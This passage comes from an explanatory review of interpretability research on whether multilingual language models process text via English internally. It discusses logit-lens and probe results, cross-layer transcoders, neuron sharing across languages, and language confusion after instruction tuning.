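The second part of their argument uses steering instead of the lens. The team changed the topic of the model's text by adding directions to its activations, much as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did to flip Spanish verbs. For example, subtracting the activation for "hate" from the one for "love" gives a direction that steers the text towards love. They made steering vectors for various topics from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then tried each vector on prompts in each language. They counted a trial as a success if the target word appeared in the right language and the text stayed coherent. Vectors made from English sentences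 generally worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model was writing in.

Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language would work equally well. But each vector is estimated from only a few sentences, and a model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more precisely, so English would give the best estimate even of a direction that all the languages share. Vectors for the same topic pointed in fairly similar directions across languages, although part of the remaining difference depended on the language of the sentences.

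The steering result shows that a direction found in English also affects text in other languages, but it doesn't establish that the direction is specifically English rather than shared across languages.

They also blended activations from two languages, for example by mixing the state for "capital of Canada" with the state for its Dutch equivalent, "hoofdstad van Canada", in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed between that of the two languages, while the language of the answer changed and tended towards English. This suggests that the languages share the fact and that the model favours English output, which is a weaker English bias than storing the fact in English.

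### Models trained on Japanese and Chinese

English might appear in the middle layers because it is English, or because it is the language those models saw most. Models trained mainly on other languages can help to separate these explanations. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters on the same three kinds of task, using 166 words:

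| Model | English in training | Japanese in training | Tokens | Middle layers in Japanese tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 2,000 billion | English |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% | 100 billion, starting from Llama 2 | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 300 billion | Mainly Japanese |

English words were nearly absent from LLM-jp's middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in gaps in Japanese sentences. Half its training data was English, so a large amount of English isn't enough to make English words dominate there. But the answers in these tasks were also in Japanese, so the Japanese words in the middle layers may just be the answer becoming readable early.

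French and Chinese prompts give a cleaner test because neither language was a main language in training. In the middle layers of LLM-jp, Japanese words scored higher than English ones when the model had to answer in Chinese, but English words scored higher when it had to answer in French. Both of the model's main languages therefore appear, and the one more closely related to the answer language appears more strongly. In Swallow, English words scored higher than Japanese ones for both answer languages.

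By the table's figures, English made up about 86% of Swallow's training text across both stages, and Japanese about 4%. That 4% was enough to make Japanese words visible in the middle layers, probably because it was concentrated at the end of training.

In translation between French and Chinese, Swallow gave Japanese more probability when the answer was French than when it was Chinese, the reverse of what relatedness predicts. The team suspects that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but could not verify this. Chinese and Japanese also share many characters, which could by itself raise the Japanese score whenever the answer is Chinese. The team selected words that the two languages write differently, but the words in its example pair, 原則 and 原则 ("principle"), start with the same character.

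One test by Zhong and colleagues suggests that the effect may go beyond vocabulary. They asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year starts. The answer is April, but Llama 2's middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when the American school year starts. "Four" appeared only in later layers. "Nine" appeared once in Swallow and never in LLM-jp. Since "nine" is wrong in any language, it can't be a translation of the right answer. However, this was a single question, and nobody tested whether the "nine" influenced anything later in the network.

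*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23 8B, a model with a broader mix of languages, with Llama 3.1 8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. The study used the lens on 54 translation tasks involving 13 languages. In English-to-Chinese translation, Aya gave some probability to several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language. Llama mostly showed English until the end of the network, and the Chinese model showed Chinese throughout most of its layers.

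The difference between Aya and Llama was statistically significant for languages including German, Russian, Spanish and Korean. Training on 23 languages reduced the effect, but English remained the strongest language in Aya's middle layers. For all three models, changing the output language affected the readout for more languages (12 of 13) than changing the input language did (7 of 13), so the lens seems to respond more to what the model is about to write than to what it has read.

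As in the work on grammatical features, Aya and Llama differ in both pretraining and instruction tuning, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Trinley and colleagues also acknowledge that some tokens probably still overlap between Japanese and Chinese, which could explain part of the Japanese in Aya's Chinese translations.

Together, these results favour a dominant-language effect over anything special about English. They all come from the logit lens, though.

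### The same activations through another probe

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked whether another method would find the same latent language. They applied two kinds of probe to the same activations, testing up to 12 models and 27 languages, mostly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The first kind uses the logit lens to decode a short text continuation from a middle layer, then passes it to GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. The main version does this five times per activation and averages the results.

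The second kind ignores words and looks at where an activation lies. The team collected activations from up to 100 texts in each language and fitted a Gaussian distribution, roughly a cloud with a centre $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$, to each language $\ell$ at each layer. A new activation $h$ then gets a probability for each language according to how well it fits that language's cloud:

$$q(\ell)=\frac{\mathcal N(h;\mu_\ell,\Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal N(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}$$

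A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) might classify an activation as French because it lies well inside the French cluster, even when the lens decodes it most strongly as the English word "lake".

This kind of disagreement was common. On INCLUDE, a set of exam-style questions that the team used in ten non-English languages, the raw lens gave much more probability to English than the GMM did, especially between the halfway and three-quarter points of the network. In Llama 3.1, for instance, the lens still showed a lot of English there, while the GMM already favoured the language of the question.

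The team also tracked how often the two probes picked the same top language for the same activation during the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B, a mainly English model, and Apertus 8B, a highly multilingual one. Agreement stayed low throughout for both models and was lowest in Apertus. The average probabilities in finished Apertus models look more alike, with both probes assigning English little probability, but probes with similar averages can still disagree on individual prompts.

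A small change to the lens can alter which language appears in the middle layers. The tuned lens, which adds a trained adjustment to each middle layer before the usual word prediction, moved probability away from English and towards the language of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it could learn to turn an English intermediate state into the French word that follows.

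The GMM is also biased. The team fitted its clouds to activations from text the model was reading, and the residual stream still carries information about the input words. A French question may therefore land in the French cloud even if the model is using shared concepts to work out the answer. In OLMo-2 the clouds stay clearly separated through almost the whole network, but it seems unlikely that this mainly English model thinks in French.

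The GMM did find English in some places. Aya-23 had a marked but temporary rise in activations that fitted the English cloud best, and Llama 2 showed a mixture of English and other languages. In Apertus, activations that left the prompt's language almost always moved towards a language other than English. So the English in the middle layers isn't entirely an artefact of reading activations as words, but how much appears and where depends heavily on the probe.

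### Which claims depended on the lens

In translation between languages other than English, Bayazit and colleagues again found that English words had the highest probability in Llama 2's layers, a lower one in Aya-23's, and the lowest in Apertus's. This supports the basic observation that English words are easier to read from the middle layers of models trained mostly on English.

The claim that such models translate into English and back was based on the lens, and neither probe directly supports it. Schut and colleagues' 41% and 71% measure how often English words become readable, not how much of the processing happens in English. Likewise, the findings on Swallow, LLM-jp and Aya-23 show only that training data changes which words are readable.

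Steering and patching results remain valid because they measure how the output changes when researchers change an activation. Bayazit and colleagues did no such experiments. They note that no true latent language is known to check a probe against, so they can show that the probes disagree but can't say which is closer to the truth. Whether the model "thinks in English" may not have a single answer, since a state can lie near English words, carry French information and work equally well in a Chinese sentence.

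### Do English readouts go with better answers?

The lens readout might predict performance even if its interpretation is uncertain. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. For each multiple-choice question, they used the lens to measure the probability of the answers in the question's language and divided it by the probability of the same answers in English. A higher ratio means the middle layers look less English.

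Smaller models looked mostly English in the middle. In Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, answers in the question's language overtook English ones from layer 22. The team then checked whether languages with a higher ratio had less consistent answers, meaning that the model ranked the options differently from how it ranked them in other languages. These are the correlations for Qwen 2.5:

| Size | Belebele (122 languages) | mMMLU (15 languages) | mHellaSwag (10 languages) |
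|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Languages that looked less English usually had less consistent answers, and often less accurate ones too. But the strongest correlations came from the test with the fewest languages. On Belebele, a reading test with by far the most languages, the relationship disappeared in the largest model. The results for Gemma were also uneven, and for Gemma 2 9B on mHellaSwag the correlation with consistency was 0.0.

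Tokenisation may also be a simpler explanation for part of the correlation. The lens score averages over the tokens of an answer, and the model predicts each token with the earlier ones in its context. Tokenisers split words in poorly covered languages into many pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict. This would raise the scores of the languages in which the model performs badly for other reasons, such as a lack of training data.

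The team's steering experiment is more informative. For each language $m$, they averaged the difference between the activations for a question in English and in that language:

$$v_{m\to \text{en}}=\text{mean}\left[\,h(q_{\text{en}})-h(q_m)\,\right]$$

Adding this vector to early layers of Gemma 2 2B made its answers in other languages more accurate and more consistent with its English answers. Subtracting it clearly lowered accuracy. The model only had to choose a letter, so the gain can't come from answering in a different language.

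Lim and colleagues interpret this as pushing the model into a shared space that happens to lie near English. But the vector contains everything that differs between the two versions of a question, including how well the model recognised the task. The benefit was also smaller in larger models, and in Qwen 2.5 32B greater consistency sometimes came with lower accuracy. Processing a foreign-language question in an English-like way may therefore help a small model, so "English bias" is a misleading name for it in this case.

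### Pretraining changes the readout more than instruction tuning does

Bayazit and colleagues also followed both probes through pretraining, from about 210 billion tokens to about 4 trillion. In OLMo-2, the GMM assigned activations to one language with high confidence from the first checkpoint. The lens results stabilised only after the first 20% to 30% of training. After that, the lens slowly began to pick a language other than the prompt's with high confidence more often, which is consistent with a growing English bias in the words it can decode.

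In Apertus, by contrast, both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training, and in the late layers they then gave the top language a probability of around 0.9. Most of the changes in both models were in the late layers. The two probes changed together in Apertus but at different times in the other model, so neither is a reliable substitute for the other.

Finally, the team compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They expected tuning to increase the amount of English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. They found little systematic shift towards English with either kind of probe. Some models were exceptions at particular layers, but the differences were much smaller than those between pretraining checkpoints.

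Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM 9B all appear in both base and instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, their accuracy on INCLUDE, which has questions in 44 languages, rose by 1.9, 3.9 and 4.5 points respectively, while their apparent latent language stayed much the same.

This agrees with what Gidi and colleagues found for verb agreement. It is useful that both probes show only small changes, since they disagree about so much else. In Swallow, by contrast, training on 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text made a new language visible in the middle layers, so further training can change the readout. Instruction tuning may change it less because it normally uses far less text, or because it teaches the model how to respond more than it teaches a language. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

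Like the comparison of agreement heads, this one doesn't isolate the effect of English tuning data. Also, on ordinary text and exam questions, the probes read activations from around the middle of the prompt, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that in Gemma 3 4B, patching the last prompt token could switch the output to English. If tuning changed only the processing at that last token, these probes wouldn't detect it. A model could then answer more French questions in English even if the probes showed no more English in its middle layers.

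## Small models trained on different shares of English

The finished models compared so far differ in size, data, tokeniser and tuning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a larger share of English. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, which removed most of these differences.

The team trained four GPT-2-style models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in five languages. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese split the rest equally. Arabic therefore made up 2.5% of the data for the 90% English model, or about 89 million tokens. The team also trained four smaller models, with four layers and 68 million parameters, on simple translated stories in the same proportions. They trained a ninth model,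 with 12 layers, on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. They trained every model's tokeniser on equal amounts of all five languages.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A cross-layer transcoder is a trained substitute for a model's MLPs, in which features do the work of the neurons. It has two steps:

$$z_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}h_\ell+b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat m_{\ell'}=\sum_{\ell\le \ell'}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}z_\ell+b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

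Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters the MLP at layer $\ell$. The encoder matrix converts it into $z_\ell$, a list of 24,576 feature activations, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder matrices then use the active features to predict $\hat m_{\ell'}$, the output of the MLP at layer $\ell'$. The sum makes the transcoder cross-layer. A feature at layer 3 has one decoder matrix for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to the last layer. If the concept of a season stays relevant from layer 3 to layer 8, the transcoder can represent it with one feature, whereas separate autoencoders for each layer might use six.

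Training penalises errors in the predicted outputs, and it penalises active features to keep their number small. The team sampled activations equally from all five languages to avoid the bias of autoencoders trained mostly on English. They stopped once the transcoder explained more than 70% of the variation in the MLP outputs, so the features may not capture everything the MLPs do. For a twelve-layer model, the transcoder needs 78 decoder matrices with about 1.5 billion parameters in total, eight times as many as the model itself, which is one reason to study small models.

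### From features to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which of the active features led to the answer. Each node is a feature at one position in the prompt, and each edge measures how strongly one feature directly affects another. One of the team's prompts was "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", which should continue with "seasons".

The team first runs the prompt and records the active features. They then hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values from that run, so that the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

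$$a_{n\to n'}=\sum_{s}\left(f_n^{\,s}\right)^{\!\top} J_s\, g_{n'}$$

Here, $f_n^{\,s}$ is the vector that feature $n$ writes at layer $s$, $J_s$ describes how the fixed network carries that vector forward, and $g_{n'}$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. In a hypothetical example, a feature for seasons writes at layers 6 and 7, and its two vectors contribute 0.8 and 0.4 to a late feature that promotes the word "seasons". The edge between the two features is then 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2.

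Finally, the team keeps only the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the answer's logit, and groups those with similar meanings by hand. The groups depend on judgement, though the team also tests them by steering. As with the "opposite of small" circuit, the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular word.

### A score for how multilingual a feature is

For each feature $f$, the team counts the text sequences in each language that activate it, $A_l(f)$, and converts the counts into shares. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

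$$p_l(f)=\frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'}A_{l'}(f)},\qquad H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

A feature active equally often in two of the five languages scores $\log 2/\log 5 = 0.43$, and one active equally often in all five scores 1. Some other distributions are less intuitive:

| English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
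| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

The feature in the third row is overwhelmingly English, but it scores higher than the feature that English and German share equally. So a middling score doesn't show which languages share a feature.

The main results count only the 100 sequences that activate each feature most. Many features in the first layers respond to a single token but can also respond weakly to unrelated tokens in other languages, and counting those weak responses would make the features look more multilingual than they are. The team then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

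### Low at both ends and high in the middle

In all the 12-layer models, which were trained on shares of English from 20% to 90%, the average score was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The paper calls this curve U-shaped, but it is an inverted U.

It also appeared in the model trained without English, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. That model can't have translated everything into English, so English isn't necessary for features that several languages share. Its training text was evenly balanced, so a dominant language isn't necessary either. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared space a fundamental architectural property, but one more model of the same architecture can't establish that. The result also doesn't show whether shared features lie closer to English in a model trained mostly on English, as some logit-lens work suggests.

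The four-layer models' scores varied little from layer to layer. The paper suggests that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge, which is plausible, since four layers leave little room for separate stages. But these models also learned from much simpler text, so depth may not be the only cause. Llama 3.2 1B, which the team included for comparison, showed the rise and fall, apart from a jump in the last layer that may come from how they trained its transcoder.

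When the next word was a content word such as "seasons", the attribution graphs showed groups of middle-layer features that were active across languages, even in the model trained on 90% English. When it was a function word, as after "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), the features were mostly specific to one language. This agrees with what Schut and colleagues found with the logit lens, but it is based on a small number of prompts.

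### Late features that set the output language

The last layers contain a few features that are active on at least half of the tokens in one language. Because the layer averages give more weight to frequent features, these few may account for much of the fall in the score near the output. The attribution graphs trace their activity back to early features and to the token vectors, so the model apparently carries information about the language through the network while its middle layers process the concept.

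To test what these features do, the team set the late features of one language to zero and added those of another, using activations from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the ranking of possible next tokens, but the team usually had to change more features or try a range of strengths to bring it to first place. The late features clearly influence the output language, but this result doesn't fully support the paper's claim that intervening on them can "reliably shift" it.

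Qian and Scherrer tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B and failed to switch its output language. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one, because a word can rise a long way in the ranking without becoming the model's answer.

English had fewer of these very frequent features than the other languages, both in the team's own models and in Llama. The team interprets this as a sign that English is the default output, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

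### Overlap with English features

Most of the results so far hardly depend on the share of English, but Harrasse and colleagues also report one measure that does. They assigned features to languages, then calculated what proportion of another language's features also belonged to English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to 84% in the model trained on 90%. In the 20% model, pairs of non-English languages overlapped by 89% on average, but in the 90% model they overlapped only slightly more than pairs that included English. The researchers conclude that more English in training brings the other languages closer to English.

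The paper's definition makes these figures hard to interpret. It counts a feature as belonging to a language if the feature is active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to both English and Arabic only if exactly half of its sequences were English and half Arabic. Almost no feature would meet this condition, so the printed definition can't produce an overlap of 77%. The team may have used a more sensible calculation than the one they describe, but until that is clear, the rise from 77% to 84% is weak evidence that English attracts other languages.

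### Why the models still do worse in Arabic

The models did not perform equally well in all five languages, despite the shared features. The model trained on 90% English failed to complete "The opposite of 'men' is" correctly in Arabic. Its graph lacked a group of features for men and women found in most of the other languages. This group appeared in the Arabic graphs once the share of English fell to 50%. When the team added the missing group to the Arabic run, the model gave the right answer.

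In other failures the group was present but weak, and features that copy "men" from the prompt outweighed it. The team corrected every failed example they tried by strengthening the group and suppressing the copying features. This shows that the Arabic output layers can use the shared features when those features are strong enough. It is weaker evidence that their absence caused the error, because the team tried strengths of up to 30 in each direction and chose the best. A strong enough push towards "women" might produce that word whatever had caused the error.

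Tokenisation probably contributes too. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53, and 89% of the Arabic tokens were fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English tokens. English "reading" splits into "read" and "ing", while an Arabic word for "inspect" splits into two pieces that mean nothing separately. The layers up to about layer 3 then have to reassemble the word. Languages whose words were split more also had weaker edges from their token vectors to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82), though other differences between the languages could contribute.

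The main text describes the tokeniser as biased towards English, but according to the appendix, it divides its vocabulary fairly and splits Arabic words because of their structure. If the appendix is right, balancing the training data can't remove this disadvantage for Arabic.

### Fine-tuning on Arabic, German or Chinese

The team then fine-tuned a base model on Arabic, German or Chinese to see what changed as it improved. For each tuned model, they continued training the base model's transcoder on the tuned model's activations. Training a new transcoder would have made comparison difficult, because two transcoders can divide the same activations into different features. With the continued transcoder, each feature has one version from before tuning and one from after, and the cosine similarity between them measures how far the feature's direction moved. The team counted a similarity below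 0.5 as a large change.

Most of the large changes were in the late layers. At layer 11, the last one, the changed features increased the probability of words in the language of the tuning data. The features of the first layer hardly changed, and the multilingual features in the middle layers changed much less than the late ones. This suggests that the model learned Arabic mainly by getting better at turning shared concepts into Arabic words, while the shared features stayed much the same.

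Applying the logit lens to individual features also suggested that early layers became better at assembling words split into several tokens in Arabic and German, but worse in Chinese. The paper attributes the improvement to changes in later layers that "propagate backward". But early layers can't depend on later ones when the model processes a prompt, so the simpler explanation is that fine-tuning changed both the early and late layers.

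The paper doesn't report what happens when the transcoder gets the same additional training on the unchanged base model. Its features might change then too, perhaps most in the late layers, so we can't tell how much of the change came from fine-tuning the model. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how often a feature is active, so the model could use a feature more or less than before even if its direction stays the same.

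The result is also difficult to apply to finished chat models. The team adapted models of at most 178 million parameters to a language that the models handled poorly, whereas instruction tuning teaches a much larger model to answer requests. The team also didn't fine-tune any model on more English. Doing so would have shown whether late changes occur after any further training or only when a model is learning to write a weak language better, and whether English tuning leaves the Arabic features unchanged.

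### Neurons that become shared during pretraining

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, tracked how shared concepts developed in checkpoints of BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1, and in a smaller model of their own. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated the sentences into the other languages. They then scored every MLP neuron by average precision, which is high when the sentences that most activate the neuron are the ones containing the concept.

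In BLOOM-560M, a neuron's scores in different languages were only weakly related at step 1,000 of pretraining. By step 100,000 they were much more similar, and changed little afterwards. At the end of pretraining, about one-sixth of the 500 best neurons for a concept in one language were also among the 500 best in another. The model has roughly 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about 0.5% of their neurons.

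Most of the sharing was in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Many neurons in the first layers also detected concepts well, but languages shared few of them, presumably because these neurons respond to particular words. The transcoder scores showed much the same pattern, but these results come from single neurons in a different family of models. As with the agreement heads, noisier measurements early in training may explain part of the increase. Translating every sentence from English may also have made the languages look more alike.

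The team then used the neurons to steer the model. They found the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish text, set them to their typical values for that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. At step 10,000, the model wrote mostly Spanish, including a passage about tremors and volcanoes for "earthquake". At step 400,000, the same procedure usually produced English, such as a report of strong earthquakes in Japan.

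The neurons still encoded the concept but no longer made the text Spanish. The model probably wrote in English by default, since English was the largest language in its data and nothing else specified a language. Neurons found in Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint, so the shift from language-specific to shared neurons isn't visible for every language.

Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the change to compression. On this view, a model has limited capacity, so after learning "casa" and "house" separately, it merges them to save space. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't test it directly by varying capacity while keeping the data constant. A model might also merge the two words because they help it predict similar text.

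### How a second language affects English concepts

If languages share features, learning a second language might change how a model represents concepts in the first. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 models of 310 million parameters. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. All had the same architecture, tokeniser and training procedure.

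Two separately trained models can represent the same relationships in differently rotated spaces, so the team first had to align them. They took the vectors of 3,000 common English words in both models, $X^a$ and $X^b$, and found the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that matched them best:

$$W^{*}=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\left\|X^aW-X^b\right\|$$

This preserves every distance and angle within a model. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as white versus red or individualism versus collectivism. For each contrast, $\hat u$ is the direction from one end to the other, and the disagreement between the models is the average difference in position over all concepts $w$:

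$$D=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{w}\left|\,x_w^a\cdot\hat u^a-x_w^b\cdot\hat u^b\,\right|$$

Two English-only models with different random starting weights also disagree, so the team subtracted the average disagreement between such models. The table gives the median excess over the eight languages. The last column is the amount they subtracted:

| What the English-only and bilingual models have in common | English documents | Excess disagreement | Disagreement between English-only models |
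|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | The same | 0.16 | 2.26 |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 | 2.26 |
| Total training | The same | 0.53 | 3.20 |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 | 3.20 |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons and on average largest in the middle layers. It remained when the team fitted the alignment at each layer separately. With equal amounts of English, a second language added only 7% to 8% to the disagreement that a different random start already produces. The excess was larger with equal total training, but the bilingual models then saw only half as much English, which could account for part of it.

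The 32 positive results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every comparison at a given amount of training subtracts the same average, taken from only three pairs of English-only models. If those pairs happened to be unusually similar, all of the results would be too high. The disagreement among the pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the excess with equal English.

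Mukherjee and colleagues used only one bilingual model for each language, so when two languages move a concept in opposite directions, the difference may partly reflect chance. They also didn't test whether the models write anything different. The paper still gives reasonable evidence of a small general shift in how the models represent English. Everyday physical words, such as body parts, moved at least as much as cultural concepts, so the shift isn't specific to culture.

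### Shared features with altered relations

A feature shared across languages can cause an English concept to change, so the two results are compatible. Harrasse and colleagues measure whether several languages activate the same feature within one model, while Mukherjee and colleagues compare two models by where an English concept lies relative to other concepts in each.

Suppose that English text mostly connects "wedding dress" with white, while Chinese text connects its equivalent with red. In an invented model, −3 on the colour contrast means strongly white and +3 strongly red:

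| Model | English word | Chinese word | Shift in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | −3 | | |
| Bilingual, separate features | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Bilingual, one shared feature | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bilingual, a shared feature and smaller language-specific ones | −2 | +2 | 1 |

English stays the same only if the languages share no features. If both languages use a single feature, text in either language changes that feature's associations, and therefore those of the English word. The fourth row is probably closest to real models, which have both shared and language-specific features.

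This would explain why the excess disagreement is largest in the middle layers, where the other two papers find the most sharing. But *Double Trouble* doesn't test the explanation. The two languages might instead compete for the same limited parameters. The shift in words for body parts fits that account at least as well, since such words probably have similar associations in most languages. A better test would check whether English concepts move towards the associations found in the second language's own text, and whether the most shared concepts move furthest.

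The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning on English text. If it shifted a shared "wedding dress" feature towards white, the feature would shift for Chinese too, but it would stay equally active in both languages. A measure of sharing would then show no change, even though the Chinese word had taken on a more English meaning.

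## English instruction data and answers in the wrong language

English-centred fine-tuning can lead a model to answer an Arabic or French question in English, an effect users can notice without any probe. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* that the wrong language can appear in a whole answer, some of its lines or a single word. In one of their examples, Command R, a model from their employer Cohere, inserted the English word "called" while writing Chinese.

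### Pass rates for lines and words

Their benchmark covers 15 languages. Its monolingual part has 2,600 prompts in the language in which the user would expect an answer. Its cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language, for example by ending with "Reply in Turkish". A language-identification program called fastText then checks every line of the answer, and a second check looks for stray words. This gives a line-level pass rate (LPR) and a word-level pass rate (WPR):

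$$\text{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad \text{WPR}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}$$

Here $R$ is the set of all responses, $E_L$ contains those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ contains those with a stray word. If 40 of 100 Arabic responses contain an English line, the line-level rate is 60%. If 3 of the other 60 contain a stray English word, the word-level rate is 95%.

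The word-level rate leaves out the worst failures, answers in the wrong language, so a model asked for Arabic that gave 99 answers in English and one in Arabic with no English words mixed in would score 100%. For languages written in Latin script, the check only detects characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a German sentence. Neither rate measures whether the answer is correct.

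Marchisio and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on monolingual prompts. These are the average line-level pass rates, in percent, for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning almost eliminated wrong-language answers in Cohere's models but created the problem in Meta's. Gidi and colleagues, however, found only modest changes in how similar agreement heads were across languages in five models, including a smaller Llama 2. A model's output language can apparently change almost completely while the components it uses for grammar stay much the same, though nobody has measured both in the same model.

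### One base model tuned on English or on several languages

The table suggests that Meta's tuning data contained too much English, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Marchisio and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two versions of a single base model, Command R Base. They trained the first on public English instruction data and then on English preference data. For the second, they added multilingual examples, most of them machine-translated. The instruction data was still 90% English, while half of the preference data was multilingual.

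| Version | Monolingual: lines | Monolingual: words | Cross-lingual: lines | Cross-lingual: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| The same, plus English preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| The same, plus multilingual preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |
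| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 |

English-only tuning made the model more likely to answer non-English questions in the wrong language, and preference tuning made this slightly worse. Replacing a tenth of the instruction mix with other languages raised the line-level rate to 98.3%. English can therefore make up most of the tuning data without causing much confusion, as long as the data also includes some answers in other languages.

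English-only tuning raised the score on cross-lingual prompts from 1.1% to 78.3%, and adding other languages at the instruction-tuning stage made no difference. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that these prompts mainly test whether the model follows an English instruction, which English data can teach. English-only tuning can therefore make a model better at following the instruction "Reply in French" even as it becomes worse at answering French prompts in French.

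The experiment explains only part of Llama's drop. English tuning lowered Command R Base's average by about 12 points, while Llama 2 70B's fell by more than 90, though the two averages cover different languages. Meta's tuning may have been longer or more intensive, or Llama's pretraining may have left it with a stronger tendency towards English.

Command R Base often translated a foreign-language instruction instead of answering it. Adding five question-and-answer examples to the prompt, none of them in the test language, raised its monolingual line-level rate to 99.0% (last row of the table) without changing any weights. The base model could already choose the right language once the prompt made clear that it should answer.

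### The right answer in the wrong language

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Within that period, the monolingual line-level rate rose from 46.0% for Llama 3 70B Instruct to 99.0% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the simplest form of the problem is avoidable. The cross-lingual rate for Llama 3.1 was lower, at 81.4%.

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, found that the problem persists in Qwen-3-32B, a model from 2025. They recorded separately whether its answer was mainly in the intended language and whether it was correct in any language. They used MMLU, the mathematical word problems of MGSM, and XQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage. The figures are percentages averaged over languages:

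| Test | Whole prompt in the target language: right language / task score | Instructions in English, question in the target language: right language / task score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.2 / 51.8 | 8.4 / 60.5 |
| MGSM | 65.6 / 66.6 | 6.8 / 57.0 |
| XQuAD | 81.1 / 55.5 | 11.0 / 52.7 |

On MMLU, Qwen answered in the right language much less often when the instructions were in English, but its accuracy went up. With XQuAD prompts entirely in the target language, BLOOM-7.1B gave 98.3% of its answers in the right language, but its task score was only 4.2. Choosing the language and solving the task are therefore separable, at least in behaviour.

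These percentages are not comparable with the line-level pass rates. An English answer to an English instruction about an Arabic question isn't obviously a mistake, so the prompts written in a single language are a fairer test. Language identification is also unreliable on short texts, which is why Marchisio and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their benchmark. Some of the apparent failures on MMLU may be errors in identifying the language.

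### The token where the language changes

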